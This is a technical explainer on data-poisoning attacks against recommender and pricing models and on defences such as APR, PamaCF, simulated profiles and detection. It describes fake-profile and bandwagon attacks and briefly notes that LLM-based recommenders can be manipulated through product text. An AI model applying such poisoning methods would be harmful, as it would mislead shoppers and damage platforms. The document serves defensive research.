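# Defending recommendation and pricing models against manipulation: adversarial training, training-data anomaly detection and production monitoring

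## How recommendation and pricing models learn from customers, and how they are manipulated

A recommender system is software that selects which products, videos or articles to show a person, and in what order. A pricing model sets prices. Online shops, marketplaces and ride-hailing platforms use both, and both learn from records of what customers clicked, bought, rated or turned down. Almost anyone can add to those records. If a seller opens a few hundred accounts and uses each one to click on his kettle, those clicks become a small part of the shop's training data, and the next version of the recommender will treat them as evidence of what shoppers like.

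Platforms have three main defences. They can train the model so that false data affects it less (adversarial training is the best-known method), remove suspicious records before training, or keep measuring the live system and raise an alarm when the measurements change (production monitoring).

### From a table of clicks to a ranked list

A recommender's data can be represented as a table with a row for every customer, a column for every product, and a mark wherever a customer clicked, bought or rated something. Nearly every cell is empty, because even a frequent shopper interacts with only a tiny fraction of the products. Collaborative filtering is a family of methods that use this table to predict which empty cells each customer would fill next, without any information about what the products are. If people who bought the same tent as Ana also tend to buy a certain stove, the stove is a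 good recommendation for Ana.

The model usually represents every customer and every product as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers per list, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Ana's embedding is (2, 0.5), the tent's is (1.5, 0) and a novel's is (0.2, 1.8). The model predicts how well a customer and a product match by taking the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. Ana and the tent score 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.0, and Ana and the novel score 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.3, so the tent ranks higher. The system scores the other products the same way, sorts them all by score and shows Ana the top k.

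Nobody picks these numbers by hand. Training starts from random lists and works through the records many times over. For the record "Ana clicked the tent" it nudges both lists so that their dot product rises, compared with the dot products of Ana and things she left alone. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the whole procedure as one minimisation,

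$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \mathcal{L}_{rec}(f_\theta(\mathcal{D})),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, $f_\theta$ is the recommender, $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ is a score for how badly its predictions fit the data, and $\Theta^*$ is the resulting set of parameters, embeddings included. After enough nudges, customers with overlapping histories have similar lists, and so do products with overlapping customers.

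Manipulators exploit this. Suppose the kettle's embedding starts at (0.3, 0.4), giving it a score of 0.8 with Ana. Several hundred fake accounts then click on both the kettle and popular camping gear. Training pulls the kettle's embedding towards those of the campers, perhaps to (1.8, 0.4), and its score with Ana rises to 3.8. The kettle now outranks the tent for Ana and for everyone whose embedding resembles hers, though no real camper showed an interest in it. A fake profile (called a "shilling profile" in older papers) is an account whose clicks, ratings or purchases somebody made up to manipulate a model. The target item is the product that the attacker wants recommended more often or less often.

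Some recommenders rely on customer and product IDs alone, while newer ones also use language models. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a language model produces the recommendations itself and others in which it turns product text into embeddings for a conventional recommender. It lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus among the systems already in industrial use. Attackers can still use fake accounts against these newer systems, and can also manipulate them through the wording of product descriptions.

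### From sales and refusals to a price

A pricing model learns from less detailed records. The shop posts a price, and the customer buys or leaves. The shop learns only whether the customer's valuation, the most she would have paid, was above or below the price. The model uses many of these outcomes at different prices to estimate a demand curve, which is the share of visitors who buy at each price. It then multiplies each price by that share to get the revenue per visitor.

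Suppose a shop tries three prices on 100 visitors each. At £15, 50 of them buy, which makes £7.50 per visitor. At £20, 40 buy, for £8.00. At £25, 34 buy, for £8.50, so the model chooses £25. If three of those 34 buyers deliberately refuse, intending to come back later, only 3 of the 300 records change, but revenue at £25 drops to £7.75 per visitor. The model then chooses £20, and the price falls by a fifth for everybody.

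Real pricing models have more data, fit smoother curves and keep experimenting, so they are harder to manipulate than this toy model. But a single refusal still doesn't show whether the customer found the price too high or was only pretending to. A round is corrupted when the sale or refusal does not reflect the buyer's true valuation. Theorists call the number of such rounds C and derive bounds on the revenue they can cost a seller.

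### Who manipulates, and what they want

According to Wang, Yu and colleagues, most attacks on particular items come from vendors who want to promote their own products or demote someone else's. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* that demotion is a special case of promotion, because an attacker can push a competitor's product out of a top-ten list by promoting enough other products into it. Rival platforms, by contrast, gain if recommendations get worse overall and users leave, regardless of which products are affected.

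Buyers want lower prices and can get them by refusing offers they would otherwise have accepted. One shopper rarely gains enough from this to justify the wait, but a large repeat customer or a coordinated group might. Suppliers want higher prices. Ride-hailing drivers, for instance, can go offline together so that cars look scarce and fares rise.

All of these attackers work under limits. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, list the common ones: attackers seldom know the platform's data or model in full, they pay for every account and interaction they add, and they have to stay below the platform's detection threshold. Researchers disagree about how tight these limits are, and are not always consistent themselves. Wang, Yu and colleagues complain that experiments often give the attacker fake accounts equal to 1% of the original dataset, which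 would be expensive (100,000 fakes on a platform with 10 million accounts). They also describe a 2023 attack that works with a single injected account, and warn that research underestimates attackers. These criticisms are compatible if experiments assume budgets that are too large and tactics that are too simple, which is probably the fairest reading.

### Poisoned records and altered inputs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data, so the model learns the wrong thing. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a trained model to change its output.

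The examples in the NIST taxonomy come largely from image recognition and computer security, but the distinction applies fairly easily to shops. The fake clicks on the kettle are data poisoning. Their effect begins when the shop next retrains its model and lasts until someone removes the records and retrains it again. Drivers who go offline change an input, but the fare formula stays the same and the fare comes back down when they return. A seller also changes an input by rewriting a product description for a recommender that reads the text at every request. The difference matters for defence because cleaning the training data does not protect against altered inputs. The distinction is less clear in a pricing model that updates after every sale, where a false refusal can change the very next price.

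Recommenders seem easier to poison than Vassilev and colleagues' general assessment implies. They call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, but a shop's recommender keeps learning from whatever outsiders send it, so anyone with an account controls a small part of its training set. The models in two of the real cases they list learned in the same way. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours in 2016, and around the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter.

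### One click, from the page and back to it

When a fake profile clicks on the kettle, the shop's server logs the account, the product and the time. Research papers represent this as a triple of user, item and interaction, which looks just like the triple from Ana's click on the tent. That night a program adds the day's log to the training set.

Training-data anomaly detection takes place between the log and the training set. Wang, Yu and colleagues describe filters that learn from labelled examples of past fakes, cluster accounts to find odd groups, or score each record by how likely it is to be malicious. The main appeal of filtering is that the fakes it catches never reach the model. But the filter has to classify individual accounts correctly, and if it also learns from recent data, attackers can manipulate it too. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors in industrial plants that operators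 retrain to keep up with gradual changes in the machinery, so an attacker can feed in false sensor signals until a later attack looks normal.

Adversarial training comes in at the next step, when the shop retrains the recommender. In the general form NIST describes, engineers generate worst-case inputs during training and teach the model the correct answer to each. For recommenders, researchers mostly disturb the embeddings or add simulated fake profiles instead. The method doesn't require identifying any fake accounts, but it takes extra computing and usually reduces accuracy on honest data somewhat.

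In the morning the new model goes live and the kettle appears in Ana's top ten. Production monitoring starts at this point. An engineer might count how many customers see each product and ask why the kettle went from 1,000 to 30,000 overnight. Deciding which jumps are worth an alarm takes proper statistics of drift, or change over time, because trends and faults cause drift as well as attackers. Monitoring detects poisoning only after it has started to affect the model's output, so Vassilev and colleagues rate detection at this stage as less desirable than prevention. They also describe "poison forensics", which traces a detected attack back to the training records responsible, so a late alarm can still lead to a cleaner training set.

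Ana then clicks on the kettle because it is in front of her, and her genuine click is logged with all the others. By the time the shop deletes the fake profiles, clicks from real customers may be keeping the kettle in the recommendations. However, Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the steady arrival of fresh data may dilute the injected records. They list the long-term effect of poisoning as an open problem, since most studies measure only the effect right after the injection.

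### Measuring the attack and the detector

A shop that monitors only its recommender's overall accuracy will probably miss targeted poisoning, which changes a handful of predictions and barely changes the average. Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging to defend against". They observe that poisoning meant to ruin a whole model is usually easier to detect, because it degrades standard performance metrics so much.

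Researchers therefore measure the target item directly. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, use the fraction of normal users whose recommendation list includes it. Chen and colleagues leave out users who have already rated the item, and *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) likewise counts only users with no earlier interaction with it. Put together, these give the target hit ratio,

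$$\text{T-HR@}k = \frac{1}{|U_i|} \sum_{u \in U_i} \mathbb{I}[i \in R_u],$$

where $U_i$ is the set of genuine users who are not yet customers of target item $i$, $R_u$ is the top-k list of user $u$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the item is on the list and 0 if it is not. If 200,000 people fit that description and the kettle goes from 1,000 of their lists to 30,000, its target hit ratio has risen from 0.5% to 15%. Papers differ in the details. The formula in Wang, Yu and colleagues divides by all users, for example, so hit ratios from two papers are not always comparable.

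A detector of fake profiles needs its own measures. Recall is the share of fake accounts that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A false positive is a genuine customer, seller or price that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine cases that it flags.

A detector can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have low precision. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 9,500 fake accounts, but it also flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 genuine ones, so only about 8.7% of its 109,400 flags are correct.

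Catching every fake at the same false-positive rate would raise precision to only 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%, and for nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine account in 9,500. Precision can look much higher on test data in which fakes are more common. On a test set of 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts, the original detector makes 950 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. The area under the curve, another common measure, doesn't reveal the problem either, because it summarises the trade-off between recall and false positives across all thresholds without accounting for how rare fakes are.

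These calculations also assume that recall stays at 95%. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses the defence and designs fake data to pass it, which lowers recall. Tramèr and others bypassed 13 published defences against evasion by designing attacks for each one. Vassilev and colleagues cite this work and want new defences tested the same way from the start.

How much the 99,900 wrongly flagged accounts matter depends on what the platform does with flagged accounts. If it closes them, it removes almost 100,000 real customers along with 9,500 fake ones. If it only leaves them out of that night's training, it loses about 1% of its genuine customers' data, which few people would notice unless the detector repeatedly flags the same kind of customer.

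## Adversarial training of a recommender: APR, PamaCF and simulated fake profiles

Adversarial training doesn't classify accounts, so it avoids a detector's false positives. Whether it protects against fake profiles at all is disputed. Most published methods perturb the embeddings during training, which is not much like adding a few hundred fake customers to the data.

### The ranking loss and its worst case

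He, He and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) credits Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) as the first adversarial learning framework for recommendation. It extends a standard training procedure, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which works through triples: a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user clicked, and an item $j$ drawn at random from everything the user left alone. The score $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the dot product of the two embeddings, and the loss (leaving out a term that keeps the embeddings small) is

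$$\mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta) = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The difference between the two scores is the margin. The function $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the predicted probability that the user prefers $i$ to $j$. A large positive margin adds almost nothing to the loss, a margin of zero adds about 0.69, and a negative margin adds more.

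For example, a user might have the embedding (1, 0), a clicked item (0.8, 0.6) and another item (0.6, 0.8). The scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the margin is 0.20 and the loss is about 0.60. Suppose the user's embedding can change by a length of at most ε = 0.5. The margin is the dot product of the user's embedding and the difference between the items, (0.2, −0.2), so moving the user in the opposite direction shrinks it fastest. A move of length 0.5 in that direction is (−0.354, 0.354), which puts the user at (0.646, 0.354). The scores become 0.729 and 0.671, the margin drops to about 0.06 and the loss rises to 0.66. A move of the same length at right angles to this one would leave the margin unchanged, which is why random noise does much less harm than noise chosen to reduce the margin.

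APR moves the items too, each by up to ε. In the example the clicked item goes to (0.3, 0.6) and the other one to (1.1, 0.8), and with all three moves together the margin is −0.59, so the wrong item ranks first. In general the worst perturbation is

$$\Delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta + \Delta).$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real recommender, so He and colleagues approximate it with a single step of length ε in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. The model then trains on the sum of the ordinary loss and the perturbed one,

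$$\mathcal{L}_{APR}(\Theta) = \mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{BPR}(\Theta + \Delta_{adv}),$$

where λ sets the weight of the second term. With λ = 1 and only the user perturbed, the example has a combined loss of 0.60 + 0.66 = 1.26. The training program adjusts the original embeddings to bring this sum down, discards the perturbation, and computes a new one for the next batch of triples.

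The second term matters most late in training. The size of each adjustment depends on 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.007 for a margin of 5. If the worst perturbation cuts that margin to 1, the value for the perturbed term is 0.27, about forty times as large. APR therefore keeps widening margins after ordinary training has effectively stopped. Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) measured this on a set of Amazon ratings in *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*. The ordinary value fell below 0.01 for more than 85% of triples within a few passes through the data. The adversarial value stayed above 0.1 for over 90% of them, even after 100 passes of APR.

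### What APR did for altered embeddings

He and colleagues first trained an ordinary recommender on Gowalla, a social network where people checked in at places they visited, and then added noise to its embeddings. They measured ranking quality with NDCG, which gives more credit the higher the right item appears in the list. Random noise of size ε = 0.4 lowered NDCG by 1.6%, while adversarial noise of the same size, chosen to do damage, lowered it by 21.2%. At ε = 0.5, a model trained with APR lost 2.9% of its NDCG, compared with 26.3% for the ordinary one. At ε = 2.0, the losses were 29.2% and 78.0%.

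APR also improved recommendations when the model was undisturbed. Across datasets from Yelp, Pinterest and Gowalla, it beat BPR by 11.2% on average. On Yelp, the share of users whose most recent visit appeared in their top 100 rose from 17.2% to 18.8%. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because He and colleagues trained a model with BPR for 1,000 passes before continuing with either APR or more BPR, and the additional BPR achieved little. The gain was larger for larger models, which suggests that APR mainly stops a big model from memorising its training data. An APR model with 32 numbers per embedding outperformed a BPR model with 64.

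This gain in accuracy was surprising, because adversarial training in image recognition tends to lower accuracy on clean images. The gain probably explains much of APR's popularity, since it gives researchers a reason to use APR even when no one is attacking the recommender. Anelli and colleagues counted more than 15 articles that had built on APR by 2021.

Scaling up the embeddings makes a model measure as more robust to noise of a fixed size without changing its recommendations. Doubling every number in every embedding quadruples all scores and leaves every ranking the same. In the worked example, the margin becomes 0.80, and the worst move of the user by 0.5 removes 0.28 of it, or 35%, compared with 71% before the doubling. He and colleagues did find that APR makes embeddings longer. They call pure scaling a trivial solution and correctly point out that it couldn't have improved accuracy.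 Still, part of the fall from 26.3% to 2.9% may come from scaling, and that part wouldn't protect against an attacker.

The noise in these tests also came from the same single-step method that APR trains against. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) raised this objection, noting that in computer vision an attack built up over several steps can be more than 60% more effective than a single-step one. The tests were also unrealistic because no one can directly edit a shop's embeddings by 0.5. Xiangnan He and colleagues chose to disturb embeddings because swapping one user ID for another doesn't add noise to a record but creates a different record with a different correct answer. That is a fair reason, but the tests didn't show how APR would do against several hundred accounts clicking on a kettle.

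### A different tolerance for each customer

APR uses the same ε for every customer. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue against this in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. A sideways move of 0.5 turns an embedding of length 1 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 4 by only about 7 degrees. An ε that barely affects one customer's recommendations can therefore ruin another's. A single value has to be small enough for the most fragile customers, which makes it too small for everyone else.

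The method, Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering (PamaCF), is supported by four theorems about a much simpler recommender. This recommender has one item, which each of $n$ users either likes (+1) or dislikes (−1). The initial embeddings of users who like the item are normally distributed around an average vector $\bar{u}$ with spread σ, and those of users who dislike it are distributed around $-\bar{u}$ with the same spread. The item's embedding starts as the average of the users' embeddings, with the signs of the dislikers' embeddings flipped. The model predicts a like if a user's dot product with the item is positive. The loss is minus the sum of each user's rating times that dot product, without the nonlinear function that BPR applies.

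Theorem 1 takes such a model after some ordinary training and compares one more ordinary pass with one adversarial pass. The adversarial pass leaves a lower probability of a wrong prediction, provided that $\bar{u}$ is much longer than the spread σ and that

$$\epsilon < \frac{\min(\|u\|, \|\bar{u}\|)}{\eta\lambda},$$

where η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Theorem 2 extends the result to data with fake users in it. The attacker may pick their embeddings freely as long as no number in them exceeds a limit α, and the adversarial pass still leaves genuine users with fewer wrong predictions than the ordinary pass would.

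Theorems 1 and 2 don't prove that the perturbation itself helps, because they also cover the case where ε is close to zero. In that case, the perturbed loss is nearly the same as the ordinary loss, so the adversarial pass amounts to an ordinary pass with steps 1 + λ times as large. Larger steps would also reduce the error faster over a single pass.

The other two theorems do depend on ε. They put upper and lower bounds on how much the error falls from one adversarial pass to the next, on clean data (Theorem 3) and on poisoned data (Theorem 4). Both bounds grow with the quantity

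$$\Psi = (1+\lambda)\,\frac{C}{\|u\|}\left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda\epsilon}{\|u\|}\right)^{-1},$$

in which $C$ is a constant for the pass in question. As ε increases, the bracket shrinks and Ψ grows, until ε reaches the limit $\|u\|/(\eta\lambda)$ and the result no longer holds. A larger perturbation is therefore better up to a limit, and the limit is higher for users with longer embeddings.

The theory gets the direction from this, though hardly the size. With a learning rate of 0.01, λ = 1 and embeddings of length 1, the formula allows an ε of up to 100, whereas He and colleagues saw accuracy collapse once ε went much above 1. Zhang and colleagues don't use the formula's numbers either. They tune one overall magnitude ρ by experiment and scale it for each user:

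$$\epsilon_u = \rho \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|u\| - \overline{\|u\|}}{\overline{\|u\|}}\right),$$

where $\overline{\|u\|}$ is the average length of all user embeddings and σ is again the squeezing function from BPR. Say the average is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A customer of average length gets a perturbation of 0.45, a customer with length 4 gets 0.66, and one with length 1 gets 0.34. The rest of the procedure is the same as in APR.

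### Results under attack

Zhang and colleagues then added fake accounts, which the APR experiments had not done. They used three datasets: Gowalla (29,858 users and 40,981 places), Yelp2018 (31,668 users and 38,048 businesses) and the news dataset MIND (141,920 users and 36,214 articles). They tested four attacks, each promoting five items that had not previously appeared in any user's top 50. In the random attack, the fake accounts click on the targets and on random other items. In the bandwagon attack, they click on the targets and on popular items. The DP attack (designed against deep-learning recommenders) and the Rev attack use optimisation to choose the clicks. None of the attackers had access to the model's internals. The attack budget was 1%, or about 300 accounts on Gowalla if that means 1% of users.

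Each cell in the table gives the target hit ratio for top-50 lists, in percent, for the undefended model, then APR, then PamaCF. Matrix factorisation uses only embeddings and dot products. LightGCN also passes information along the graph of users and the items they clicked, and neural matrix factorisation replaces the dot product with a neural network.

| Data and model | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
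|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, matrix factorisation | 0.148 / 0.201 / 0.070 | 0.120 / 0.184 / 0.064 | 0.201 / 0.034 / 0.021 | 0.246 / 0.261 / 0.079 |
| Yelp2018, matrix factorisation | 0.035 / 0.012 / 0.010 | 0.073 / 0.057 / 0.028 | 0.223 / 0.185 / 0.135 | 0.153 / 0.098 / 0.045 |
| MIND, matrix factorisation | 0.032 / 0.083 / 0.012 | 0.169 / 0.068 / 0.016 | 0.023 / 0.008 / 0.000 | out of memory |
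| Gowalla, LightGCN | 0.234 / 0.089 / 0.053 | 0.639 / 0.332 / 0.194 | 0.231 / 0.190 / 0.116 | 0.718 / 0.655 / 0.336 |
| Gowalla, neural matrix factorisation | 0.404 / 0.094 / 0.074 | 0.887 / 0.477 / 0.168 | 0.047 / 0.046 / 0.032 | 0.210 / 0.426 / 0.186 |

The figure 0.148 means 0.148%, not 14.8%, since the paper's column headings carry a percent sign and another defence scores 1.304, which would be impossible for a fraction. So the random attack on Gowalla put an average target in front of about 44 people. With APR the target reached about 60 people, and with PamaCF about 21.

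These attacks are weak. A top-50 list holds 50 of Gowalla's 40,981 places, so the average place appears on roughly 0.12% of lists. The random attacker used about 300 accounts to raise a place from invisible to slightly above that average. The place's owner might find that worth paying for, but it is far from control of the recommendations, and it is little evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker with ten times the budget.

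PamaCF beat the undefended model in all 19 tests. APR lowered the hit ratio in 14 of them and raised it in five. Some of the five increases may be chance. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times, and under the random attack on Gowalla the APR results had a standard deviation of 0.091, so APR's 0.201 is not clearly different from the undefended model's 0.148. But two of the increases are too big to dismiss as chance. Under the random attack on MIND, the hit ratio was 0.083 with APR (standard deviation 0.013) and 0.032 with no defence (0.007). Under the Rev attack on the neural model, APR doubled the hit ratio from 0.210 to 0.426. APR's best result, a cut from 0.201 to 0.034 under the DP attack on Gowalla, is just as solid statistically, yet on Yelp2018 APR reduced the same attack's effect by only 17%. APR's results vary so much that testing it on one dataset with one attack could be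 misleading.

Compared with its best competitor, PamaCF reduces attack success by an average of 44.92% according to the paper's introduction, but 49.92% according to its results section. The individual reductions in the main results table average 48.9%, so the second figure is more likely to be correct.

On clean Gowalla data, the defenses also improved accuracy. The share of held-out places recovered in the top 20 rose from 11.35% to 13.06% with APR and 13.48% with PamaCF, and PamaCF raised NDCG from 7.16 to 10.94. GraphRfi, a detector built into the recommender, lowered that share to 10.43%. Oddly, the undefended model's NDCG also rose, from 7.16 on clean data to 8.17 after the DP attack added 300 fake accounts. With LightGCN it rose from 8.27 to 10.10. PamaCF's NDCG advantage over plain LightGCN is 24% on clean data and 1% under the DP attack, and almost all of that difference comes from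 changes in the undefended model. The most likely explanation is that the undefended model was less well tuned in some runs than in others. If so, the largest accuracy gains come partly from comparison with a poor baseline. The gains in the APR paper are easier to trust because ordinary training got the same number of passes.

### From moved embeddings to fake accounts

Zhang and colleagues argue that APR should work against fake profiles because poisoning harms the model through its embeddings, so an attack amounts to a perturbation like any other. If the fakes move each embedding by no more than ε, the loss after the attack can't exceed the loss under the worst perturbation of size ε, which APR has trained the model to keep low.

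This reasoning holds as long as the attack is that small. In the example in the previous section, the fake clicks moved the kettle from (0.3, 0.4) to (1.8, 0.4), a distance of 1.5. That is three times the ε of 0.5 at which APR works best, and He and colleagues couldn't raise ε to 1.5 without ruining the recommendations.

A deeper difficulty is that the shop trains on data that already includes the fakes. In the worst-case calculation, the embeddings are moved after a clean model has been trained, so the correct answers stay correct. In a real attack, the attacker has changed those answers. The loss doesn't distinguish fake clicks from genuine ones, so when a triple consists of a fake account, the kettle and some other item, APR still widens the margin in favour of the kettle and makes it resistant to noise. On this view, adversarial training could strengthen an attack as easily as weaken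 it, and one would expect APR to raise the hit ratio now and then, as it did in five tests.

The loss is also an average over all the genuine records, so a targeted attack barely changes it. The target items in these tests weren't on any user's recommendation list at the start. A model could keep its average loss low under every perturbation of size ε and still recommend a kettle to a few dozen people who don't need one.

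The same experiments also tested SharpCF, a variant of APR. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023), which proposed it, criticises APR for having no theory to explain why perturbations help on new data. SharpCF uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which aims for tolerance of small parameter changes by looking for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Zhang and colleagues found that it improves accuracy about as much as APR does. It gave no protection against fake accounts on Yelp2018, where its hit ratios match the undefended model's to within 0.003 percentage points under all four attacks. On Gowalla they were higher than the undefended model's under every attack, for example 0.303 against 0.201 under the DP attack. Training a recommender to tolerate parameter changes can therefore make it more accurate without protecting it from fake profiles.

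There isn't yet a good explanation for PamaCF's 19 out of 19. The theorems are about a recommender with one item, where no item can push another off a list. Zhang and colleagues looked at one random user and found that PamaCF had moved the items she really liked closer to her and the target further from them, which describes the success more than it explains it. PamaCF also held up when the attackers promoted items that were already popular. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), by the same six researchers, likewise sets the perturbation user by user and reports better accuracy than its competitors, and it adds a test with an adaptive attack. Independent replications would help more at this point, because both sets of results come from one group and share the same undefended Gowalla baseline, including its odd NDCG figures. *PORE* (2023), whose own defence has a mathematical guarantee, seems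 right to list adversarial training among the empirical defences, which have worked in tests but have no guarantee beyond them.

### Simulated profiles on the defender's side

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) propose training with something that resembles an attack instead of with noise in the embeddings. They argue that small changes to parameters don't reflect how poisoning works, so training with such noise does badly with practical models, which are very good at fitting whatever data they have. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field, repeats the objection.

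Their alternative is adversarial poisoning training, in which the shop adds its own fake users, called ERM (empirical risk minimisation) users. The shop chooses their profiles to lower the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training records. Retraining the model with each candidate profile would be the ideal test but is far too slow, so Wu and colleagues estimate each profile's influence on the risk and keep the helpful ones.

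The name "simulated fake profiles" is a little misleading, since these profiles are added to the training data as an attacker's would be, but are meant to help the model. Roughly, the benefit comes from giving sparse data more weight. Suppose campers who own the tent usually want the stove, but only a dozen of them have clicked on both. Several hundred fake clicks on the kettle can easily outweigh a dozen real ones. If the shop adds invented campers who click on the tent and the stove, more records support the real pattern and the kettle's share of the evidence shrinks.

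Wu and colleagues report that the method was clearly more robust than its competitors under five attacks on four datasets, and that it improved accuracy on new data in most cases. They also prove that it can raise the upper bound of robustness to poisoning. Taken literally, a higher upper bound allows the model to be more robust but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

The definition also has a weakness, because the shop calculates the risk on its own records and some of those may be fake. An invented user who clicks on the kettle and the tent lowers the loss on the attacker's records, so a procedure that uses only the average may occasionally add invented users who help the attacker. If fakes make up 1% of accounts, the genuine records should dominate. This is less clear when a large batch of fakes targets a small, tight group of customers.

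In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) get their extra data from the models themselves. They start from the same two observations, that robust models need more genuine data and that recommenders have very little of it per customer. Three of them also wrote *Fight Fire with Fire*, and they again doubt that noise in the parameters protects against poisoning.

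Triple Cooperative Defense trains three recommenders together on ratings. In each round, each pair of models predicts ratings for products that customers haven't rated. The ratings they agree on are added to the third model's training data alongside the real ones, with agreement serving as a proxy for confidence. If two models both predict that Ana would give the stove four stars, the third trains as though she had. More models would make the agreed ratings more reliable but take more computation to train, and three is the smallest number that lets each model learn from two others. The method deletes no records, so unlike a detector, it can't remove genuine customers by mistake.

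The weakness of relying on agreement is that all three models learn from the same poisoned table. If the fake profiles have pulled the kettle towards the campers in all three, two models will both predict that Ana would love the kettle, and that prediction will be used to train the third. Voting removes mistakes that the models make separately, which is useful with sparse data, but a successful attack produces the same mistake in all of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that the defence was more robust than its rivals in experiments on three datasets. Presumably the models differ enough early in training for voting to filter out much of the attack's effect.

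The same paper warns that researchers usually design attacks against an undefended recommender and then try them on a defended one, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. It therefore also reports a test with an attacker who trains against the paper's own cooperative defence, improving the fake profiles as the models become more robust. This attack posed a greater threat than the same attack designed without considering the defence. None of the four attacks in the PamaCF table adapted to the defence in this way, so the hit ratios there are best taken as what a defence achieves against attackers who don't know about it.

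### Popular products get more popular

Accuracy rose in nearly all of these experiments, but which products get recommended also matters to a marketplace. Anelli and colleagues compared the products that ordinary BPR and APR recommended on two small datasets, MovieLens (943 users and 1,682 films) and a set of Amazon ratings (3,915 users and 2,549 products).

On the Amazon data, APR raised recall by 2.6% and NDCG by 4.6% compared with BPR. It also raised the average popularity of recommended products by 23% and cut the share of recommendations that went to products outside the most popular fifth from 35.4% to 28.3%. The proportion of products that appeared on at least one top-50 list fell from 99.4% to 90.6%. The number of products on nobody's list rose from 16 to about 240, which had the same effect on their sellers as a successful demotion attack.

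The cause is how BPR picks its triples. It draws the clicked item from the records, so popular products often fill that role, and it draws the other item from the whole catalogue with equal probability. On the Amazon data, the top fifth of products had 57% of the ratings, so the average product in that group was the clicked item almost three times as often as it was the other item. For the average product outside the group, it was about half as often. Ordinary training has the same imbalance, but its adjustments soon become tiny. APR keeps them large, so popular products keep rising and the others keep falling for as long as training lasts.

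On MovieLens there was almost no effect. Average popularity rose by 0.4%, and the number of films on people's lists didn't change. Anelli and colleagues suggest that the Amazon data suffered more because it is sparser, with ratings in 0.8% of its cells, but two datasets are too few to confirm this. If they are right, the effect could be worse for real shops, whose tables are even sparser (Gowalla's is 99.92% empty). The comparison was also slightly unfair to APR, since the APR models had 200 passes of training and the BPR models had 100. This probably matters little, because the BPR adjustments had become so small by then.

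Popularity bias may also partly explain APR's failures on Gowalla. The average place there has 25 recorded visits. A target that all 300 fakes click on has about 300, which makes it look like one of the most popular places on the network, so a method that favours popular items would favour it. Nobody seems to have tested this idea, and the DP attack counts against it, because that attack's fakes also click on the target and APR mostly stopped it when the model was matrix factorisation. Measuring hit ratios and product coverage in the same experiment would test the idea with little extra work. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and target hits, so their results don't show whether obscure places with only genuine visits lost visibility along with the targets.

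### Computing and tuning

APR evaluates the model a second time at each step, with the perturbed embeddings, so a pass takes roughly twice as long as a pass of BPR. It also starts only after ordinary training has finished, because He and colleagues found the perturbations useful only once a model has started to overfit. PamaCF also uses the length of each embedding in the calculation, which adds almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues needed a single consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090) and several hours for most of their defence experiments. That is manageable for research on 30,000 users, but doubling the training time would matter to a shop that retrains every night on ten million accounts. Cooperative training requires training three models instead of one, and the extra ratings add further computation.

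The amount of computation an attack needs is a poor guide to how well APR defends against it. The random and bandwagon attacks take seconds to generate, while the DP attack on MIND ran for days on an 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU and the Rev attack didn't fit into its memory. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla, APR removed most of the DP attack's effect but gave no protection against the random and bandwagon attacks. With LightGCN and neural matrix factorisation on the same data, it reduced the effect of the random and bandwagon attacks by 46% to 77% and that of the DP attack by at most 18%.

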